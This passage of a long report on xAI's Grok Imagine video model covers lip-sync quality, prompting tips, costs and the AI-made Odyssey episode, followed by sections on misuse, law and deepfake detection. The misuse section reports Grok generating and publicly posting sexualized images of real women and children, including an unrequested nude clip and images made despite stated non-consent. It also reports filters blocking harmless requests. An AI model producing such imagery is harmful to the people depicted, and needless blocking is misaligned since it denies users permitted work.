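- They would prefer version 1.5 to Veo 3.1, at 1,028, about 56% of the time.

MiniMax H3 had the highest score, 1,140, but the margins of error were too wide to separate it from the next few models. Version 1.5 had ranked 4th in August. By October, six models that were not on the August list ranked above it, including Seedance 2.5, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and two versions of FLUX 3. It fell five places rather than six because the original Gemini Omni Flash, 3rd in August, was no longer listed. Artificial Analysis has since switched to new prompts, so later scores are not directly comparable with October's.

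Based on these ratings, a buyer who cares about talking characters could reasonably try Seedance 2.5 or MiniMax H3 before Grok Imagine, though the ratings don't establish that either model has better lip sync.

### What reviewers wrote

Few of the available reviews look closely at mouth movements, though doing so could have filled the gap the ratings leave.

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, DeepLearning.AI's article on version 1.0, relied on rankings. At launch the model ranked first on Artificial Analysis in both text-to-video and image-to-video, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1. On Arena it ranked first in image-to-video but fourth in text-to-video, with a score of 1,362, just behind Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. The article lists dialogue among the model's outputs but doesn't assess its quality. It discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, has a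 personal investment in Artificial Analysis.

Those first places on Artificial Analysis were almost certainly for silent video. The article gives a price for Kling 2.5 Turbo "without audio", and Artificial Analysis doesn't pair silent clips with clips that have sound. A model can rank first for silent video and still have poor lip sync, so the February ranking doesn't contradict TechSpot's reviewer, who had the sound on and found the lip sync poor that same month.

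TechSpot's remark is a single sentence about two clips, and it presents lip sync as a problem for generative AI in general. The reviewer doesn't say whether the timing was off, the mouth shapes were wrong or the lips moved when they shouldn't have. The remark is still useful evidence, because the ratings with sound are consistent with it. But it concerns version 1.0, so a buyer would need to test version 1.5 before assuming it has the same problem.

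The written evidence is thinner from April on. International Business Times praised the lip sync in Musk's Shiba Inu clip, but that praise has the problems described earlier. In June BASENOR listed lip sync among the features of Video 1.5 Preview and argued that generating sound and picture in one pass produces more natural dialogue. It based this argument on the model's design and didn't describe anyone watching a clip. The same post is the source of the doubtful 1404 figure.

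Activant Capital, an investment firm, ran a side-by-side test in June. It gave one prompt to Grok Imagine, Veo 3, Seedance, Kling, Runway and Sora 2, and asked each for eight seconds of 720p video. It concluded that no single model led and that different models suited different creative problems. The prompt describes a woman with no spoken lines who types on a transparent laptop and swipes at a glowing chart while the camera approaches from behind and then circles her.

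## Making a clip in which someone speaks

xAI documents the model's limits, prices and settings in detail but gives little advice on getting good speech. Most of the tips on wording come from companies that offer the model on their own sites. They sometimes contradict each other, and none of them backs its advice with a test.

The API gives the most control over the settings, but app users have a simpler route. Since November 14, 2026, they have been able to make images and videos inside the Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026).

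### Text or a starting picture

Scenario, a platform that hosts the model, recommends text-to-video for dialogue because "there is no source frame to fight against" (*Grok Imagine Video 1.5: The Essentials*, 2026). That reason is doubtful, because Video 1.5 animates a first frame even when the request contains only text. The user never receives that frame, according to *Video Generation* in xAI's developer documentation.

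Scenario may still be right about the results. The hidden picture comes from the prompt, so it will probably show someone ready to talk, while an uploaded holiday photo may show a person laughing in profile. In that case a better picture would solve the problem.

Starting with a picture also lets the user check the size and angle of the face before paying for a video, and keeps the face the same in every take. xAI's image model makes a picture for $0.04. As in a lip sync test, the face should be large and look towards the camera, with no hand or microphone in front of the mouth. The size of the face probably matters more than anything in the prompt, because every model in the tests by Ma and colleagues did much worse on full-body shots.

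Testers should start from an image in which the speaker's mouth is closed. For a clip that will be published, an image with slightly parted lips and some teeth showing should leave the model less to generate from scratch. This is an inference from how image-to-video works, and nobody seems to have tested it.

The clip keeps the picture's proportions and ignores any other aspect ratio setting, so a user who wants a vertical video has to crop the picture first. A vertical frame suits a single speaker because it can show the face in more detail. A vertical 720p frame is usually 1,280 pixels tall, so a face that fills a third of its height is about 427 pixels tall, compared with 240 in a horizontal frame.

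### Length and resolution

Clips can last from 1 to 15 seconds. By default, the API makes an eight-second clip at 480p, so a developer who doesn't set the resolution gets the least detail in the mouth. Video 1.5 generates 1080p directly, while the cheaper Video 1.5 Lite enlarges a 720p clip, so the lips start with only 720p detail.

A 480p draft is a cheap way to check the wording and pace, but it is little help in judging the lip sync. A second request at 1080p will probably produce a new performance, with its own mistakes, rather than a sharper copy of the draft.

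The hosting companies disagree on clip length. Scenario suggests ten seconds or more so that motion and sound have time to develop, while AdGreetz's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Is Now Available* recommends five to eight seconds for the most stable results. For a talking clip, it makes more sense to base the length on how long the line takes to say.

### Writing the line

People speak English at roughly 2.5 words a second in ordinary conversation. A reasonable clip length is the number of words divided by 2.5, plus two seconds for silence at the start and end. Twenty words need about ten seconds, and a clip of the maximum length, 15 seconds, holds about 32.

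xAI fits in slightly more. In xAI's *Reference-to-Video*, a sample clip has two people exchange 37 words in 15 seconds. That is about 2.5 words a second even with three changes of speaker, so they must talk faster than that between the gaps. It is a sensible upper limit. In faster speech each lip closure is shorter, and the model has fewer frames in which to show it.

Scenario advises keeping spoken lines short and putting them in quotation marks. Writing numbers as words also makes the model less likely to misread them.

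If the prompt describes a remark without giving the words, the model makes them up. *Grok Imagine 1.5 and Seedance 2.0 4K on PixVerse* (2026) includes a developer's example prompt in which a woman "snaps a cockney one-liner", without specifying the line. This may be fine for comedy, but not when the wording matters.

### Speaker, voice and camera

The prompt should identify the speaker by something visible, such as "the woman in the green coat", and describe the tone in a few words. If only one person is in the frame, the model can't assign the line to the wrong face. For scenes with many reference images, xAI recommends a small cast and a fixed place for each person or object.

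A conversation is less likely to show lip-sync errors if each shot focuses on one person. xAI's two-person sample starts with a wide shot and then cuts to a view over the man's shoulder. After the cut, the shot mostly shows the woman's face, so any errors in the man's mouth movements would be hard to notice.

Developers can choose up to three preset voices per request and assign them to speakers with numbered tags in the prompt. They can combine a preset voice with a starting picture to fix both the face and the voice. Only trusted partners can use their own recordings. A preset voice limits the clip to 720p, so the user has to choose between a consistent voice and a more detailed mouth. For a series of clips with the same character, the voice usually matters more, because viewers will notice if it changes at every cut.

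Video 1.5 also accepts pinned frames, which are pictures that the clip must show at set moments. A pinned frame in the middle of a sentence forces the mouth into the shape in the picture, whatever the sound is at that point. The moments snap to a grid of a third of a second, which is longer than a typical syllable, so pinned frames can't correct individual sounds. They are better placed in pauses, and a last frame with a closed mouth gives the speaker a clean finish.

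Scenario recommends a single camera move per clip. For speech, a fixed camera is safest, and a slow push towards the face is next best because the mouth gets larger in the frame. An orbit turns the face into profile and hides half the lips.

### A ten-second example

Suppose a bakery wants a short clip of a fictional owner saying this 20-word line: "My grandmother opened this bakery in nineteen sixty-two. We still use her oven, and on most mornings it even works." At an ordinary pace, the line takes six to eight seconds, which leaves room for a pause between the sentences. The lips have to close six times, in "my", "grandmother", "opened", "bakery", "most" and "mornings".

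This prompt follows Scenario's advice to put the subject, action and camera first and the sound last:

> A baker in her fifties rests both hands on a shop counter and faces the camera across it. She is alone. The camera holds a still close-up at eye level, in soft window light. She waits a moment with her mouth closed, then speaks to the camera at an unhurried pace, proud at first and drily amused at the end. She pauses between the two sentences. When she finishes, she closes her mouth and smiles.
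>
> AUDIO: The baker says in a warm, low voice, "My grandmother opened this bakery in nineteen sixty-two. We still use her oven, and on most mornings it even works." The room is quiet, with no music or narrator.

If the clip starts from a picture, the prompt doesn't need to describe the baker, the light or the counter. Scenario advises describing only what changes, which here means her speech, her pauses and the smile.

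The table lists faults likely on a first attempt. The remedies are suggestions inferred from the settings and from how these models work.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| The lips stay apart on "bakery" or "most" | Move the camera closer or use 1080p. If one word keeps failing, replace it: "kitchen" needs no lip closure. |
| She rushes, or the clip ends before "works" | Cut "on most mornings", or ask for 12 seconds. |
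| The voice plays over a closed mouth | Write "says to the camera", and start from a picture with parted lips. |
| Her mouth keeps moving after the line | Pin a last frame with the mouth closed, or trim the end. |
| Her head turns away during the line | Remove other actions and ask her to keep looking into the lens. |
| The voice differs from take to take | Choose a preset voice and accept 720p. |
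| The sound is late by the same amount throughout | Keep the take and move the soundtrack in a video editor. |

It is best to change one thing at a time and make several takes after each change.

### Takes, selection and repairs

Scenario offers one to four variations per run, and developers can send several requests to xAI at once. If three takes in ten are usable, four takes give a 76% chance of at least one usable take (1 − 0.7⁴). The API's links to the clips are temporary, so it's worth downloading every clip before choosing one.

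The checks in the testing checklist also help in choosing between takes. If only the first sentence is good in one take and only the second is good in another, an editor can join the two at the pause, provided both use the same starting picture and preset voice. A three-second shot of the oven, which costs $0.42 at 720p, can cover the join.

Extending the clip may harm its lip sync. According to xAI's *Video Extension* (2026), the API can add two to ten seconds to a clip, but only with the older video model, even if Video 1.5 made the original. xAI lists lip-synced speech for Video 1.5 and Video 1.5 Lite, but not for the older model. The source clip can't be longer than 15 seconds, so an extended clip can last at most 25 seconds, and one longer than 15 seconds can't be extended again.

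A better way to add a second spoken line is to save the first clip's last frame and use it as the starting picture for a new Video 1.5 clip with the same preset voice. The cut should fall between sentences, when the mouth is closed.

Editing with a prompt also runs on the older model and accepts at most 8.7 seconds of video, so the ten-second bakery clip is too long. Editing might suit a shorter line, since xAI advertised in January that users could animate any character with their own performance. Someone could film themselves saying the line and have the character copy their mouth movements, though xAI published no measure of how closely the lips match.

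### Current prices and speeds

The $0.05 a second reported for version 1.0 was the 480p price. *Grok Imagine Video vs Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, a comparison by the reseller AI/ML API, lists the older model at $0.05 a second for 480p and $0.07 for 720p. The 720p price matches the $4.20 a minute in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

xAI charges $0.08, $0.14 or $0.25 a second for Video 1.5, depending on the resolution, plus $0.01 for a starting picture. Preset voices are free. xAI's *Image & Video Overview* gives a starting price of $0.02 a second for Video 1.5 Lite. It lists lip-synced speech for both models but doesn't compare the quality.

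A seven-minute video made of 15-second clips has 28 clips. Generating five takes of each would produce 140 takes, or 2,100 seconds of video, and cost $105 at $0.05 a second.

| Model and resolution | Per second | One 10-second take | Seven minutes, five takes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 480p | $0.05 | $0.50 | $105 |
| Older model, 720p | $0.07 | $0.70 | $147 |
| Video 1.5 Lite, lowest price | $0.02 | $0.20 | $42 |
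| Video 1.5, 480p | $0.08 | $0.80 | $168 |
| Video 1.5, 720p | $0.14 | $1.40 | $294 |
| Video 1.5, 1080p | $0.25 | $2.50 | $525 |

Starting pictures would add $1.40 to the seven-minute totals for Video 1.5.

Five takes per clip may not be enough. If three in ten takes are usable, each clip has a 17% chance of five failures in a row, so about five of the 28 clips would still have no good version. Making takes one at a time and stopping at the first good one is slower but cheaper. It needs 3.3 takes per clip on average, which lowers the 720p cost to about $196, and every clip ends up with a good version.

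Generation time depends on the service. xAI says Video 1.5 Fast, the version in the apps, takes about 25 seconds to make a six-second 720p clip. For the API, xAI warns that a clip can take up to several minutes, and that longer or higher-resolution clips take more time. Segmind's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Image to Video* lists a run time of about 43 seconds. At the speed of Video 1.5 Fast, 2,100 seconds of video would take nearly two and a half hours if the clips were made one after another, and much less if they were made in parallel.

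### The AI-made *Odyssey*

The best-known attempt at a long film with Grok Imagine began with an argument about the casting of Christopher Nolan's *Odyssey*. Musk had been attacking the film, and in July 2026 he promised a full-length, "historically accurate" version by the end of the year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film* (2026). When xAI announced Video 1.5 in June, it had already promoted an *Odyssey* trailer that David Thompson made entirely with the model.

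A seven-minute first episode came out on October 23. EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) names the collaborators as the director Dev Walker and Wonder Studios, an AI production company founded in 2025. The announcement didn't give the number of episodes to come.

*Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Walker and the studio edited the episode from Grok Imagine footage. Each clip is limited to 15 seconds, so seven minutes needs at least 28 clips. The Grok Imagine account offered to describe the full production process if viewers asked. The number of takes would be the most useful detail.

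One viewer complained that the hard cuts made it obvious where one prompt ended and the next began, and Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that people ridiculed the jarring transitions and plastic-looking characters. Reference images can keep a face the same from clip to clip, but they don't guarantee that different characters look different. In *Grok’s AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, Vargas (2026) found the episode's ancient landscapes convincing but criticized its "interchangeable faces and robotic performances".

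Critics of the speech mostly objected to the writing and delivery. 凤凰网's *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's review, describes a narrated backstory that seems endless, followed by one bearded face after another shouting stiff lines. Narration makes sense for a filmmaker who doesn't trust the lip sync, but here it bored the reviewer. Others mocked the modern English dialogue in a film that Musk had advertised as historically accurate.

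The Belgian film blogger Alexander (2026), in *Musks Odyssee is 7 minuten AI-slop waar Homerus van zou vloeken*, noticed that while one character talks, the others stand still and stare into the distance until their turn. Motionless listeners don't mouth the speaker's line, so they would pass a lip sync test, but they look lifeless. A prompt can give the listener something to do that leaves the mouth closed, such as looking down or putting a cup on the table.

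Some reactions were positive. TechCrunch's reviewer found the episode less ugly than expected and thought some moments could pass for real actors on a real sea. Some users on X called it a step forward for AI video.

Generation costs can hardly explain why the first release was so short. Generating five takes of every shot in a two-hour film would cost about $9,000 at the 1080p price, and Wonder Studios says it has raised more than $15 million. Most of the complaints were about the script, the performances and the editing, and more takes alone would not have fixed those.

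## Clips of real people: misuse, limits and ways to check

Better lip sync makes it easier to fake a clip of a real person speaking without leaving visible faults. Lips should close on a *b*, so a viewer who sees them stay apart can doubt a clip without knowing anything about the speaker or the source. As models improve, fewer fakes have such faults. Convincing mouth movements can also make a doubtful voice sound right.

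A model's average quality matters less to a forger than to a filmmaker, because the forger needs only one good take. At xAI's current prices, a forger can generate thirty ten-second takes at 720p for $42, and at least one would probably be good even if the model usually fails. A better model would therefore mostly save the forger time and money.

Most of what is known about Grok and real people concerns sexualized pictures, not false speech. That record is relevant because it shows how the company's filters handled photos of strangers that users supplied, and a talking clip can start from such a photo.

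### The sexualized images

Problems with how Grok Imagine depicts real people began in its first days. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge used its "spicy" video setting on a generated picture of Taylor Swift and got a clip of her topless, though the reporter hadn't asked for nudity.

The larger scandal began on X, where users had been asking Grok since at least May 2025 to undress women in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Independent reported that on December 29 X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Within days they were using it on a huge scale, mostly on women and girls, and some of the people pictured were children.

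The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized imagery of women. Its review covered nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, covered 11 days and also counted images of men and children. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualized, or 65%, which scales up to about three million of the 4.6 million images it sampled from.

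With a sample that large, sampling error alone would move the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. Sorting mistakes or a different definition of "sexualized" could move it much further. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH's figure of 23,338 corresponds to about 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, although that number is near the middle of the range.

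Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't examine the original photos or prompts, or determine consent. Some of the three million images may therefore show consenting adults or people who don't exist. There is little doubt about the scale, though. The New York Times figure works out at about 8,300 images an hour and CCDH's at about 11,400, while a separate count over 24 hours on January 5 and 6 found 6,700 an hour.

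Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

These estimates cover images that Grok posted on X. The material was more graphic on Grok's own website and app, where Grok Imagine runs. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics examined 800 pieces of content recovered from the website and app and found that almost a tenth were photorealistic depictions of very young people in sexual activity.

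### Blocks, restrictions and investigations

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on January 10, and restored access on February 1. Malaysia blocked it from January 11 to 23 and lifted the block after X added safety measures. The Philippines blocked it from January 16 to 21 and restored access after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

On January 9, in its first restriction, the company stopped Grok from posting images in reply to users who didn't pay. Everyone could still edit pictures with a button on X or in the Grok app. On January 14, the company announced that Grok would no longer alter photos of real people on X to put them in revealing clothing, but paying users and people using the separate app could still get such images. By March 19, only subscribers could use Grok Imagine on the website or in the app. A paywall makes users easier to identify but doesn't restrict what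 the model generates.

Reuters tested the new limits in January. Nine of its reporters gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other, and in many cases told it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. With so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% is too small to show that the filters had improved. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a similar Reuters finding, which probably came from the January tests rather than a new one.

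Investigators have moved more slowly than the countries that blocked the tool.

| Authority | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened an investigation into X in January; by October 14 it was deciding whether X had broken the law |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms; no outcome by December 3 |
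| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on February 3; Musk did not attend a hearing on April 20 |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Found in June that Grok had violated privacy law |
| UK and Irish data protection authorities | Opened investigations in February |
| California attorney general | Opened an investigation on January 14 |

Ofcom has narrowed its investigation of X. The News International reports that the regulator found that some users who hadn't verified their age could reach pornography on X, and that X then changed its systems. Ofcom will keep monitoring the age checks, but the rest of the investigation concerns illegal content and how X handles complaints.

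The EU case depends partly on whether X had to assess Grok's risks. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services each year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

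*Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes three US cases by plaintiffs from Wisconsin, Tennessee and California. Two concern sexual images made from school photos. In the third, a survivor of child abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of the abuse. The company denies responsibility and says that users generated the depictions. Users can also be liable for what they prompt, whether or not xAI is. Masnick (2026) reports on the technology blog Techdirt that xAI sued a user in July and that police have arrested several people for making abuse images with Grok, in some cases after reports from X.

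### What the rules and filters cover

During the scandal, xAI's acceptable use policy barred users from depicting real people "in a pornographic manner", sexualizing or exploiting children, and violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity (the right to control commercial use of one's identity). It is unconfirmed whether the legal terms issued in October under the company's new name keep this wording.

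None of those rules bans realistic clips of real people outright. A satirical clip of a politician may be acceptable while an unauthorized advert using the same face is not, and software given only a photo and a prompt can't reliably determine whether the person agreed. For Sora, OpenAI instead asked people to record themselves before others could use their likeness.

Voice samples raise the same question of consent. Among developers, xAI lets only trusted partners use their own recordings, but it is unconfirmed whether the app checks that a subscriber's voice sample is of their own voice.

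All the outside tests described above concern sexual images, so they give little evidence of how often Grok Imagine refuses to make non-sexual clips of a public figure announcing something false. Better lip sync affects these clips most.

Many users complain instead that the filter blocks harmless requests. On Reddit and X, they describe getting a "content moderated" notice, sometimes after the video has begun to generate. These reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people rarely post about requests that worked. They are compatible with the Reuters results, since a filter can block harmless prompts and still let harmful ones through. xAI counted 41 million videos a day in early 2026. At that volume, wrongly blocking 1% of harmless requests would annoy users about 400,000 times a day. That gives the company a commercial reason to loosen the filter, while regulators press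 for a stricter one.

### Laws on synthetic likenesses

The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act, covers only intimate images. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the law has made it a crime since May 19, 2025 to knowingly publish such images, real or synthetic, without the person's consent. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove them and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Federal Trade Commission guidance (FTC, 2026) lists penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC takes complaints at TakeItDown.ftc.gov about platforms that ignore a request or offer no way to make one.

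That act doesn't cover a fake clip of a clothed executive announcing a merger. The executive may have a claim under state law, or under older rules on fraud, defamation or the commercial use of someone's identity. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly protects a person's voice, including simulations of it. Almost every state also has criminal rules on deepfakes, but what they cover varies.

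Courts may strike down some of those laws. In July xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes people in photos appear undressed. Masnick, who has no sympathy for Grok, thinks the company has a good case because the ban is so broad that it is probably unconstitutional.

The EU's AI Act covers even ordinary talking clips if they are deepfakes. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it was made with AI. The disclosure must be clear to people when they first encounter the clip, so an invisible mark in the file is not enough. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes personal use, even when someone posts a deepfake on social media. The duty therefore applies to an advertising agency or an influencer who regularly earns money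 from clips, but not to someone who makes a deepfake as a private prank.

The European Commission's definition of a deepfake includes people who "can plausibly exist", while Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions real persons, places and events. The fictional bakery owner in the earlier example could therefore count as a deepfake if customers would take her for the real owner. A bakery that advertises in the EU would be wise to label the clip. For an obviously fictional work such as the *Odyssey*, the European Commission's text of Article 50 requires only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

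Companies that provide generators have a separate duty to mark their output in a form that software can detect. This duty also began on August 2, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Grok Imagine had been on sale for a year by August, so the later date probably applies to it. Breaching either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

An EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content also took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia can't yet enforce the ban. This enforcement gap matters less for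 Grok than for small apps, because the EU's AI Office directly supervises AI features built into very large platforms such as X.

| Rule | Covers a clothed person saying something they never said? | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act: crime of publishing | No | May 19, 2025 |
| Take It Down Act: removal within 48 hours | No | May 19, 2026 |
| EU: users must label deepfakes | Yes, if the use is professional | August 2, 2026 |
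| EU: providers must mark output | Yes | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for older systems |
| EU: ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate content | No | December 2, 2026 |

A deadline in Britain also concerns intimate content. Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Tracing the clip

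If you receive a suspicious talking clip, you should first check where it came from, because this works equally well however good the lip sync is. You can start by finding the earliest copy and seeing who posted it. A public speech should have other recordings, a transcript or reporters who were present. If the clip is a private message from a relative or a boss asking for money, the quickest check is to call that person on a number you already have.

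A reverse image search can find the material a clip was made from. Image-to-video generation starts from a still picture, so the first frame is the one to search. If it matches an older photograph in pose, crop and background, and the person then starts talking, somebody has almost certainly animated the photo. A match with an older video is weaker evidence, since the clip may be a genuine excerpt. Finding no match proves little, because a forger may have trimmed the beginning or started from a generated picture.

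A clip's length is a small clue to its source. A new Grok Imagine clip lasts at most 15 seconds and an extended one at most 25, so an uninterrupted two-minute shot of someone speaking is unlikely to come straight from Grok Imagine. It could still come from an avatar or dubbing tool.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is a record, stored with a file, of where the file came from and what happened to it. The most common standard is C2PA, also known as Content Credentials. The software that makes or edits the file computes a digital fingerprint of the content, then signs the fingerprint and a note of what the software did. If someone later changes the content without adding to the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. Anyone can read the record with a free online checker.

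An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that the generator makes to the pixels or sound. Unlike C2PA data, it can survive when someone copies the picture without the attached record. Finding it takes a matching detector, which usually recognizes only its own maker's watermark. Google's SynthID tool, for example, can show that a clip came from a Google model, but a negative result doesn't show whether Grok made it.

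It is unconfirmed whether Grok Imagine's videos carry C2PA data or an invisible watermark. If the December deadline applies to Grok Imagine and the company complies, new clips should now have some machine-readable mark. Readers can check for C2PA data by downloading a new clip directly from Grok and opening it in a C2PA checker. Finding an invisible watermark would require the right detector, and results from a new clip may not apply to those made before the deadline.

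It is best to ask the sender of a social media clip for the original file, because platforms often discard the attached origin data when they compress an upload, and a screen recording never contains it. Missing origin data is therefore normal for both real and fake clips. A valid signature from an AI company, however, is strong evidence that its model made or edited the file.

A visible logo is weaker evidence, whether it is present or missing, because anyone can crop one out of a generated clip or paste one onto genuine footage to make an embarrassing statement look fake.

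### What the mouth can still reveal

The sounds *m*, *b* and *p*, which require closed lips, are an established forensic clue. In 2020, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues built a method for detecting deepfakes from these sounds, because fakes at the time often failed to close the mouth. A viewer can apply the same check by hand by finding several of these sounds in a clip and stepping through the frames around each one. A single missed closure is not enough to show that a clip is fake, because a closure lasts only about two frames and may be lost in a copy with a low frame rate, and heavy compression can blur the line between the lips.

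The value of this check depends on how often generators fail, and companies are trying to make them fail less. Suppose half of fake clips show a clear failure, 5% of real clips seem to, and a viewer initially thinks a clip is as likely to be fake as real. The middle row of the table uses those figures, and the last row shows the result if better lip sync reduces failures to one fake clip in ten.

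| Fakes with a visible failure | Chance of a fake if you see one | Chance of a fake if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 34% |
| 10% | 67% | 49% |

With the better model, the absence of visible mouth faults is almost no evidence that a clip is real. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any fault. As the fault becomes rarer in generated clips, its absence becomes weaker evidence that a clip is real, though seeing it is still some evidence that the clip is generated.

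Joint generation makes detection even harder for software that looks for poor sync. Generated clips can score higher for sync than real recordings, as they did in the *Avatar V* comparison, so a detector that flagged low scores would flag real recordings first. Mouth shapes may still reveal a fake when the overall score doesn't, especially in full-body shots and scenes with two people, where the models make more mistakes. But the tests by Stephen and colleagues showed that a single viewer doesn't spot these mistakes reliably either.

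### How well people and detectors do

People are little better than chance at spotting deepfakes in general. In a 2024 review of 56 studies with about 86,000 participants, Diel and colleagues found that average accuracy was 55.5% overall and 57.3% for video, neither reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of those fakes were made with older methods, so people are unlikely to do better on today's clips.

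A familiar voice is also poor evidence that the real person is speaking. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly recognized a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Deepfake detectors that do well in the laboratory often do badly outside it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that were circulating in 2024, including 45 hours of video. The detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they rank fakes above real items, was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The clips predate Grok Imagine, so the study can't show how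 well today's detectors handle its videos.

Part of the reason may be that detectors rely on quirks of their training data. Smeu and colleagues (2025) found that the fake videos in two widely used collections began with a very short silence, which alone was enough to separate real from fake almost perfectly. A detector trained on those collections could score very well without analyzing mouth movements, then fail on any fake that starts with sound. A detector's advertised accuracy is more useful if it was measured on clips from the generator in question after a social network had compressed them.

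General chatbots are unreliable at detecting AI-generated video, including Grok, which people on X often ask whether a video is real. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, showed three chatbots Sora videos without their watermark. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but a chatbot's explanation of why a clip looks authentic, however fluent, doesn't replace a test result.

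Even a good detector can raise many false alarms when fakes are uncommon. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of fake clips and 90% of real ones, and a newsroom uses it to check 100 clips, ten of them fake. It will flag nine of the fakes and nine of the 90 real clips, so half of the clips it flags will be real. Agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have been trained on the same collections and make the same mistakes. A flag is a good reason to check the clip's source before publicly accusing anyone of lying.
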